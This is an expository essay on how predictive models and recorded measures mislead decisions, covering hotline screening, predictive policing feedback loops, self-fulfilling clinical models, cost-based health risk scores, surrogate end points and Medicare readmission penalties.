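De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that experts can easily leave gaps in the outcome data by being good at their jobs. At a child-abuse hotline, workers decide which calls warrant a home visit, and if nobody visits, nobody sees what a social worker would have found. If the workers always dismiss a certain kind of call, the data contain no outcomes for it. A visit may also lower the risk to the child, so even the available outcomes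 partly reflect the agency's help.

The researchers propose learning from the experts' decisions where the experts agree, and from the recorded outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one worker handles each call, so the researchers can't observe agreement directly. Instead, they train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimate how much each worker's past cases influence a given prediction. If the model is confident and its confidence comes from many workers' cases rather than those of one or two, they infer that the workers would agree.

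In hotline data, the method improved precision for high-risk cases that the workers recognized but the recorded outcome missed. But it assumes that workers who agree are right. They may share a prejudice, and as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, the data alone can't rule that out. If every worker wrongly dismisses calls about a certain kind of family, the model will learn to dismiss them with high confidence.

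### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In the cases so far, the model learned from decisions that had already been made. When the model also guides the next decisions, an early mistake can keep producing evidence that appears to support it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simple mathematical model of a police force.

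One officer patrols two areas. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in the first area and a black ball for each in the second. Each morning, the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. An area with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, which find more crime to record.

If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols should end up evenly split. Instead, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so in one run out of five, one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the long-run share of red is usually between 50% and 70%. However long the officer patrols, she never learns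 that the areas have the same crime rate, and an early imbalance tends to persist.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second, the share of patrols going to the second area approaches 100%. Because few patrols then visit the first area, it produces fewer and fewer new records and appears safe, even though an officer who went there would still find a crime on one visit in ten.

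That result describes the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. In this urn, the black count grows roughly as the 1.1th power of the red count. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the officer would need nearly 8,000 years of daily patrols before black outnumbered red by two to one. When the areas are this similar, the starting counts matter far more in practice than the difference in crime. A larger difference speeds up the process, and so does discarding old records.

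Whether the outcome is bad also depends on what the police want. Ensign and colleagues assume that each area's share of patrols should match its share of crime. If the police only wanted to find as many crimes as possible, they would do best to always patrol the second area, where they would find 11 crimes per 100 days instead of about 10.5 under a proportional split. But whatever their aim, if they never patrolled the first area, their records would be useless for measuring crime there.

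### Simulations of Oakland

The paper builds on work by Lum and Isaac, who simulated the effect of PredPol, a commercial prediction system, on drug policing in Oakland, California. PredPol is based on a mathematical model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime raises the expected crime rate in its area by an amount that fades over time. Lum and Isaac used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, and found that the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

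Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, which they used as the starting numbers of balls. Estimated drug incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so a proportional split would give the first area 56.7% of patrols. In simulations of 1,000 days, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the first area's share of patrols moved towards 100%.

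Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's predictions fluctuated widely from one run to the next and didn't settle on the correct split, whereas the urn model moved steadily towards one area. PredPol's result still counts against using the software to measure crime. Both tests are simulations, so they don't show how often the loop occurs in real police forces.

### Resident reports and filtered records

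Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from an area that has no patrols. Let w be the weight given to residents' reports, 1 − w the weight given to crimes that officers find, and λ₁ and λ₂ the crime rates. In the long run, the first area's share of patrols, x, must equal its share of new records:

x = λ₁[(1 − w)x + w] ÷ {λ₁[(1 − w)x + w] + λ₂[(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]}

This is a rearrangement of the equation Ensign and colleagues derive. For two areas with rates of 10% and 11%, the first area's correct share of patrols is 47.6%. If reports and officers' finds have equal weight, it gets 46.4%, which is nearly right. If reports have a weight of only 5%, it gets 29%. With the Oakland rates and equal weights, the busiest area gets 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

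The loop should therefore be weak for crimes such as burglary, which police mostly hear about from victims, as long as victims everywhere are equally willing to call. It should be stronger for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls. Much of the alarm about the Oakland simulations concerns drug offences, for which the loop is probably strongest.

The remaining distortion comes from counting every crime an officer finds equally, wherever she finds it. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, about 90% of the crimes found will come from there even when both areas have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90% of the crimes found in that area and 10% of those found in the other. In the urn, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime, and adds a ball of the first colour only if the second is different. On any day, the chance of adding a red ball is then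 x × λ₁ × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) × λ₂ × x. Dividing the first chance by the second cancels the patrol shares, x and 1 − x, and leaves the ratio of the crime rates.

This applies the weighting idea from the bail example by discarding records instead of weighting them. A police force could filter the data this way without changing the prediction software. In the simulations with this filter, the urn settled on the correct shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. The filter should apply only to what officers find, since residents' reports don't depend on patrols. It can't help with an area that officers never visit, because there are no finds from there to keep.

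The proof assumes a very simple world in which the software has only the number of crimes recorded in each area, patrols don't deter anyone, and both officers and residents detect crime in proportion to its true rate. Ensign and colleagues consider the last assumption among the most important, and say that their remedy might fail without it. If residents of one area are less willing to report burglaries than those of another, even a perfect filter on the crimes officers find would leave that difference in the data.

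### Harmful models that look accurate

Hospitals often check a model after they start using it by comparing its predictions with new patients' outcomes. But by then the model influences treatment, so those outcomes partly depend on its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a harmful model can pass this check and a useful one can fail it.

Their main example concerns palliative radiotherapy, which can relieve or delay the effects of end-stage cancer but has side effects. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

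In this invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not change survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but doubles it for those with fast-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |
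| No one | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Only patients with fast tumours | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |

When the hospital moves from the first row to the second, 200 more of its 2,000 patients die within six months. Yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC rises because the model predicted that patients with fast tumours would do worse, and withholding their treatment widened the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 50. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

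van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. In simulations, they found that these could arise with treatment effects of ordinary size, sometimes with an increase in AUC of more than 0.1. Good accuracy on past data offers no protection, since the conditions for harm depend only on how the treatment works and who stops or starts getting it. The idea of withholding treatment from patients with a poor outlook is also realistic. Doctors have prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, that are meant to spare such patients treatment expected to be futile.

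### Calibration after deployment

In the radiotherapy example, checking the model's calibration (whether its probabilities match what happens) would have revealed a problem. The model learned from the hospital's old records that 40% of patients with fast tumours survive, but only 20% do under the new policy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatments. If its predictions match the outcomes both before and after deployment, the outcomes haven't changed. Either every kind of patient gets the same treatment as before, or treatment changed only for patients whose outcomes it doesn't affect.

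Poor calibration after deployment therefore shows that outcomes have changed, but it doesn't prove harm. The direction of the error suggests whether outcomes improved or got worse. But a new drug or a different mix of patients could produce the same error, so the hospital would need to find out what else had changed.

Retraining can remove the warning sign while the harm continues. If the hospital refits the model to patients treated under the new policy, the model will predict a 20% survival rate for those with fast tumours. The new version is well calibrated and has an AUC of 0.75. Its lower estimate also appears to confirm that radiotherapy would be wasted on these patients, even though they are dying because they no longer get it.

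### Useful models that look wrong

Now suppose the hospital has never offered radiotherapy, and uses the model to find the patients most likely to die so that it can treat them. Its results change from the third row of the table to the fourth. Survival rises from 45% to 55%, while the AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.65. The model also predicts 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, but 40% of them now survive. The model looks worse by both measures because the hospital prevented many of the deaths the model predicted. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, survival would return to 45%.

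A fall in AUC can thus be a good or bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to tell which, given the previous treatment policy and whether the model directs treatment to high-risk or low-risk patients. Their rule holds only if the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. They offer it for judging past deployments, not as a plan for monitoring new ones.

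For new models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving randomly chosen caregivers access and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They say that guidance from the United States Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring after deployment, but seems to focus on predictive performance rather than patient outcomes.

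Regular retraining can also reverse the benefits of a useful model. Suppose the hospital gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 30%, and retrains the model each year on the previous year's patients. In the first year, the model predicts 20% for patients with fast tumours, so they get treatment and 40% survive. The retrained model predicts 40%, which is above the cutoff, so the next year's patients go untreated and only 20% survive. The year after that, the hospital treats them again. Of every 1,000 patients with fast tumours, 200 more die in each untreated year, because the hospital withholds treatment on the basis of survival rates that the treatment itself produced.

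## Records that measure something else

Payment records can be a poor guide to who is ill, even though hospitals bill insurers for almost everything they do, which makes the records about as complete and accurate as any. Spending on a patient falls when her health improves, but it also falls when she can no longer get to a doctor.

### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they and other payers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with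 the same score.

The model uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol others above the 55th. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015.

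The model predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, they also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These measures of severity matter because a count of illnesses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illnesses, the real gap was wider than the count shows.

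The scores were misleading because the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues put the difference at $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Possible reasons for the overall difference include transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' own attitudes. The study doesn't measure how much each contributes. In a *Nature* article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus point out that spending is low by definition when people can't get treatment.

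### Three labels for the same patients

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same features and training method and differed only in what they predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
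|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A strong correlation across all patients is therefore a poor guide to who gets one of a small number of places.

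The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the programme's cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. None of the retrained models came close to 46.5%.

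Doctors could correct the scores but made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### Spending when people lose access

Spending can mislead in the same way when the comparison is between years. Roughly,

spending = need × share of needed care received × price

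Suppose an insurer covers people with diabetes at a cost of $10,000 each. Their nearest clinic closes, and as their condition worsens they need 10% more care but get only 70% of what they need. At the same prices, spending falls to $7,700 each (10,000 × 1.1 × 0.7). Spending would have fallen to the same amount if the clinic had stayed open and a new drug had reduced their need for care by 23%.

A model that predicts next year's spending would treat the two cases alike. Because its features come from last year's claims, the patients' scores would start to fall soon after the clinic closed, even if nobody retrained the model. If the programme admitted only people with a predicted cost above $9,000, these patients would also lose their extra nurses soon afterwards.

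Replacing the label with a count of illnesses would help less here than it did in the comparison between Black and white patients. People who see a doctor less often also get fewer diagnoses, so the recorded number of illnesses could fall along with spending. Blood tests would be a better guide, but only for people who still get tested.

The fall in spending might not last, because untreated diabetes can damage the kidneys and dialysis is expensive. The model's estimates might then rise again years later, too late to prevent the damage. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with one another and didn't follow people who lost access, so their study can't show how large or lasting such a fall would be. But the $1,801 gap shows that spending can differ substantially from need even among people with insurance.

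### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart specialists faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, premature heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them would prevent deaths.

Researchers ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to answer this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), they recruited 2,309 heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on everyone. Only the 1,727 patients whose premature beats a drug had suppressed went on to the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

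Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 patients on placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarizes, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 of 743 on placebos had died.

| Group | Patients | Deaths from arrhythmia | Other cardiac deaths | Other deaths | All deaths |
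|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 43 | 17 | 3 | 63 |
| Placebo | 743 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 26 |

Of the patients on active drugs, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide. The drugs had their intended immediate effect, since everyone in the main trial had responded to one of them at the start. But deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were more than twice as common among the people who took them.

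Other early signs would not have revealed the danger either, because fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other nonfatal events were about equally common in both groups. A monitoring system that tracked only those events would have rated the drugs as safe as a placebo. The researchers couldn't explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

A model could have made the same mistake. Trained on data from untreated heart-attack survivors, it would have learned, correctly, that people with fewer premature beats are less likely to die suddenly. If doctors had then used it for patients on encainide, its estimates of their risk would have fallen as the drug suppressed the beats, while their true risk more than doubled.

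### Surrogates and Prentice's criterion

A doctor who judges such a drug by premature beats is using them as a *surrogate*. In *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005) define a surrogate end point as a biological measure that researchers can obtain sooner, more cheaply or less invasively than the health outcome they care about, and use to infer a treatment's effect on that outcome.

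In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a test of whether a treatment works. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The central requirement is that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate has to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know the surrogate's value for a patient, knowing which treatment she had doesn't help us predict her outcome any better.

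An invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows what can happen when it doesn't.

| Group | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, beats suppressed | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Placebo, beats not suppressed | 700 | 5% | 35 |
| Placebo, all patients | 1,000 | 4.1% | 41 |
| Drug, beats suppressed | 800 | 6% | 48 |
| Drug, beats not suppressed | 200 | 9% | 18 |
| Drug, all patients | 1,000 | 6.6% | 66 |

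The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 30% to 80%. Within each group, patients with suppressed beats are less likely to die than the rest. Yet 25 more people die on the drug than on the placebo, because it adds four percentage points to every patient's risk of death through some other mechanism. A model trained on the placebo group, with premature beats as its only feature, would predict 26 deaths among the patients on the drug, when 66 actually die.

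Prentice's requirement fails in this trial because patients with suppressed beats have a 2% risk of death without the drug and 6% with it. But the researchers can discover this only by waiting to see who dies, and they chose a surrogate to avoid that wait.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, coined the term *surrogate paradox* for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. They showed this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy the criteria statisticians had proposed until then.

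For example, suppose the risk of death depends only on the number of premature beats an hour, and is 4% at ten or fewer and 20% at thirty. Without treatment, 1,000 patients all have ten premature beats an hour, and 40 die. A drug eliminates these beats in 800 patients but raises them to thirty an hour in the other 200. The average falls from ten to six, but deaths rise to 72, with 32 in the first group and 40 in the second.

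This drug meets Prentice's requirement, since it affects deaths only through the beats, and having fewer beats never harms anyone. Deaths rise because the drug removes beats from people who don't benefit from losing them and adds beats in people whom they can kill. A model that used each patient's count could predict the 72 deaths, but a hospital that tracked the average count would think the drug was working.

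*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate. One is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the invented trial. Another is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in people other than those for whom the surrogate matters, as with the drug that lowered the average.

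Finally, VanderWeele asks whether a confounder explains why the surrogate and the outcome vary together. For instance, a badly scarred heart might cause both premature beats and sudden death, in which case removing the beats would not prevent the deaths. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out such common causes.

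If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", doctors can have more confidence in the surrogate, though this is still a subjective judgement. Statisticians have tried to make it less subjective. For example, *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that involve only observed data, so researchers can test them.

### Construct validity

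Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as depression. They call these things constructs, and a questionnaire has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) applies this idea to computer systems. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, summarizes this and related work as arguing that such systems often assess an unobservable construct through an observable proxy, and that a mismatch between the two causes many unfair results. In the care-management programme, the construct was health need and the proxy was spending.

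*Discriminant validity* is the part of construct validity that concerns what a measure should not capture. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a depression questionnaire will usually pick out some anxious people. But if it predicts anxiety as well as it predicts depression, a psychologist can't be confident that it measures depression.

Coston turns this into a statistical test for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst names at least one outcome that the model may reasonably predict, such as a law student's grades, and one that it should not, such as the student's race. The same scores are then recalibrated → 

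one set of probabilities for each outcome, using held-out data. The analyst computes each person's loss under each set and tests whether the loss is higher for the forbidden outcome. With several permitted outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and shuffles them many times to see what ranks would arise by chance.

A model that passes probably predicts the permitted outcomes better, because the test limits the chance of a false pass, usually to 5%. A failure is inconclusive because the model may track the forbidden outcome, or the sample may be too small to show that it doesn't.

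### Race, gender and law school grades

Coston applied the test to models that use applicants' admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades will be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, later grades and passing the bar exam. An ordinary logistic regression passed for gender but not for race. A version designed to hide race also did not pass for race, although it would have looked fine in a simple comparison of correlations.

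The result for race may have little to do with what the models learned. In these data, 93% of students are white, so a score with no information about race could give everyone a 93% chance of being white and have a log-loss of only 0.25. For above-median grades, a score with no information has a log-loss of 0.69, and getting below 0.25 would be hard even with a good model. Coston recalibrates the scores separately for each outcome to prevent differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but recalibration doesn't make a lopsided outcome harder to predict.

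Coston also analyses predictions of reoffending to show the limits of the test and the need for other checks. One limit is that the permitted outcomes must reflect the real target better than the forbidden one does, which is hard to guarantee when, for example, the data record arrests instead of crimes.

The test also misses problems that nobody has thought of. The manufacturer of the care-management software had chosen spending as the label. To catch the error, someone would have had to name spending as an outcome the score should not track.

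### When a proxy is good enough

Every label for health need is a proxy, because nobody can observe need directly. A count of chronic illnesses, for example, leaves out pain, severity and anything a doctor hasn't diagnosed. Whether a proxy is adequate depends on the decision it is used for. An insurer setting next year's budget can use spending as the label because spending is what it needs to predict. Spending became a bad proxy for health need when health systems used it to choose between patients who received different amounts of care for the same illnesses.

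A proxy can guide a decision when the gap between it and the target stays the same across the comparison the decision requires. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high will show whether a fever is going down, but not whether a patient has a mild fever. If a health system is choosing between patients, the gap shouldn't differ systematically between them. The gap also needs to stay constant over time if the system is following a trend, and to be unaffected by the treatment if it is choosing one.

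By this standard, spending may be a reasonable way to rank patients who have equal access to care, but it can't show whether their health improved after a clinic closed. Premature beats can help doctors find the heart-attack survivors at greatest risk, but using them to decide whether those people should take encainide was disastrous. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a surrogate can predict survival even when changes that a treatment causes in the surrogate don't predict changes in survival, because the treatment may also affect survival directly.

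Even an accurate measure of need may be the wrong basis for a decision. A school may know which students are likely to drop out but not which ones it can help, or how. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions should judge a predictive tool by its effects on decisions and outcomes. They cite Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on students' success.

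The same doubt applies to the improved labels for the care-management programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from it, but a patient with two chronic illnesses who is one missed appointment away from an emergency may benefit more than a patient with six who already has excellent care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of the number of illnesses. But lack of access can lower avoidable costs too, if people stay away from hospital when they need it. Black patients would make up 21% or 27% of those with the highest scores, depending on which label a health system chose, but neither percentage measures how many of them the programme would help.

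## Targets and rewards attached to the recorded number

Medical spending can diverge from medical need even when nobody tries to influence it, but people do try to influence a number that affects their income. A hospital fined when too many patients return can respond by giving better care. It can also treat returning patients without formally admitting them, or record more of their illnesses so that a high return rate looks excusable.

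A fall in a recorded number is weaker evidence of improvement when targets or rewards are attached to it. Suppose 30% of hospitals improve their care in a given year. Without a penalty for readmissions, readmissions drop noticeably at 60% of the hospitals that improved and, by chance, at 10% of the others. A hospital with a drop therefore has a 72% chance of having improved. With a penalty, hospitals of both kinds look for ways to lower the number, and readmissions drop at 70% of the hospitals that improved and 40% of the others. Drops are now almost twice as common, but a hospital with a drop has only a 43% chance of having improved.

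### Medicare's readmission penalties

In March 2010, the US Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program for Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The programme fines hospitals whose patients return more often than expected after treatment for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Fines began in October 2012 at up to 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments, and the maximum later rose to 3%.

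Suter, Li and colleagues (2014), in *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization for Acute Myocardial*, explain that a readmission is an unplanned admission to any acute-care hospital, for any reason, within 30 days of discharge. Emergency department visits that end with the patient going home don't count. Neither do observation stays, which are short stays that Medicare pays for as outpatient care, even when the patient is in an ordinary ward.

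Readmissions fell after the announcement. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* that between 2006 and 2014 the unadjusted readmission rate fell from 18.9% to 16.0% for heart attacks, from 23.0% to 21.4% for heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% for pneumonia. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and illnesses, the rates were almost flat until the spring of 2010. They then fell by between 0.05 and 0.09 percentage points a month until the fines began, and more slowly afterwards.

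The penalties have been based on only some Medicare patients, because the measure left out people in private Medicare Advantage plans. According to the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*, this omission shifts nearly $300 million a year in penalties between hospitals, more than half of the total.

### A new claim form

Medicare judges hospitals on a risk-adjusted rate, so that those with sicker patients don't look worse for that reason alone:

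adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × average rate

The expected rate comes from a model that uses the illnesses recorded on each patient's earlier insurance claims. Suppose the observed, expected and average rates are all 20%. If doctors start recording more illnesses, the expected rate might rise to 21%. The adjusted rate then falls to 19%, even though the same number of patients return.

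In November 2010, 81% of admissions nationally listed nine or ten diagnoses, the most that the electronic claim format allowed. Medicare then introduced a format with room for 25, and by January 2011, 70% of admissions listed eleven or more. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) recalculated the adjusted readmission rates using only the first nine diagnoses per claim. With all the diagnoses, the yearly decline was 1.04 percentage points steeper between the program's announcement and its first fines than before the announcement. Using only nine reduced that difference by 48%, to 0.54 points.

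An earlier analysis by University of Michigan researchers attributed 63% of the fall to diagnosis coding, according to the university's *Hospital readmission reduction*. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the programme and by 20% at other hospitals. Ody and colleagues think the form explains this better than gaming of the formula does. The increase happened within about two months, and the formula ignores many diagnoses that appear only during the admission being judged, so a hospital gaming it would have had to exaggerate a patient's illnesses before that stay. Hospitals in the programme also had sicker patients, whose diagnosis lists the old limit had cut short more often.

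The remaining decline, which didn't depend on the extra codes, was 1.35 percentage points over 30 months beyond what the earlier trend would have produced. But readmissions fell by similar proportions for conditions the programme didn't cover and at exempt small rural hospitals. Ody and colleagues conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the health system, by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed.

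MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that adjusted rates continued to decline after 2014. It suggests that hospitals may have been recording illnesses more completely as other payments came to depend on those records.

### Patients who returned without being admitted

Observation stays became more common over the same years. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, measured how this affected the fall in readmissions, using a sample of 8.9 million hospital stays. They used only the first nine diagnoses, so the new claim form doesn't explain their result. By the usual definition, readmissions for the three conditions fell from 22.14% before the programme to 20.65% after the fines began. When observation stays were counted both as first stays and as returns, the rate fell from 23.32% to 22.66%. Including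 them reduced the measured decline by 55%, from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66.

Under the usual definition, the three targeted conditions improved by 0.35 points more than other conditions. Under the broader definition, they did 0.10 points worse, a difference small enough to be chance. The 55% and Ody and colleagues' 48% can't simply be combined, because the first refers to the total decline over several years and the second to a change in the speed of the decline.

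Hospitals had reasons other than the readmission fines to use observation. Medicare's auditors were refusing payment for short admissions, and from 2013 a rule discouraged admitting patients likely to stay for fewer than two midnights. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* found that observation grew only slightly faster for the targeted conditions than for other conditions, by 0.02 percentage points a month after the fines began. The difference should have been much larger if hospitals had mainly been avoiding the fines. The reclassification distorted the readmission rate regardless of motive.

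*Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) counted readmissions, observation stays and emergency visits between January 2012 and September 2015. Added up over the period, the monthly trends amount to about one fewer readmission per 100 discharges, one more observation stay and one more emergency visit. Patients were returning more often while the official measure improved. Treating them without a full admission may have been good care if they were less ill than earlier patients. The study starts after much of the fall in readmissions had already happened, so it can't show whether other kinds of visit replaced readmissions in 2010 and 2011.

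In *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) found that 27% of returns at one Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023 were emergency visits or observation stays, which go uncounted.

### The dispute over deaths

Some doctors feared that hospitals would turn away people who needed to be admitted. Two large studies published in 2018 checked Medicare records for extra deaths and reached different conclusions.

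Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, divided 8.3 million hospital stays into four 30-month periods, two before the program was announced and two after. They weighted the patients to make the periods comparable and measured deaths within 30 days of discharge. Among heart-failure patients, the death rate rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by 0.49 after the announcement and by 0.52 after the fines began. The two later increases exceeded the first by 0.22 and 0.25 points, or roughly 25 extra deaths per 10,000 discharges. For pneumonia, the corresponding differences were 0.22 and 0.40 points. For heart attacks, mortality fell after the announcement.

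Khera and colleagues analysed about 9 million hospital stays between 2006 and 2014. They calculated an adjusted death rate for each month and fitted a line that could bend in April 2010 and October 2012. Deaths after discharge were rising for heart failure and pneumonia, but had been for years before the programme. Neither bend was statistically significant for any of the three conditions.

The two sets of results are easier to compare in the same units. The average of a 30-month period falls at its midpoint, 15 months from the boundary. If the slope changes by b points per month at the boundary, the gap between the averages on either side therefore changes by 15b. The table applies this to Khera and colleagues' estimates for the announcement.

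| Condition | Change in trend, Wadhera and colleagues (points) | Change in trend, Khera and colleagues (points) | 95% interval, Khera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.22 | +0.09 | −0.03 to +0.23 |
| Pneumonia | +0.22 | −0.08 | −0.18 to +0.03 |
| Heart attack | −0.26 | −0.06 | −0.20 to +0.08 |

The heart failure results are compatible. Khera and colleagues found no significant change in the trend, but their confidence interval barely includes the increase that Wadhera and colleagues reported. The pneumonia results conflict because the baselines differ. Wadhera and colleagues saw almost no increase in deaths before the programme, whereas Khera and colleagues saw a steady one, so a later rise looks new against the first baseline but expected against the second.

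The result also depends on when the counting starts. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of within 30 days of discharge, they found no significant increase for any of the conditions after the fines began. Khera and colleagues found that deaths in hospital fell as deaths after discharge rose. If hospitals discharged more patients who were close to death, some deaths would move from the in-hospital count to the post-discharge count without any additional deaths.

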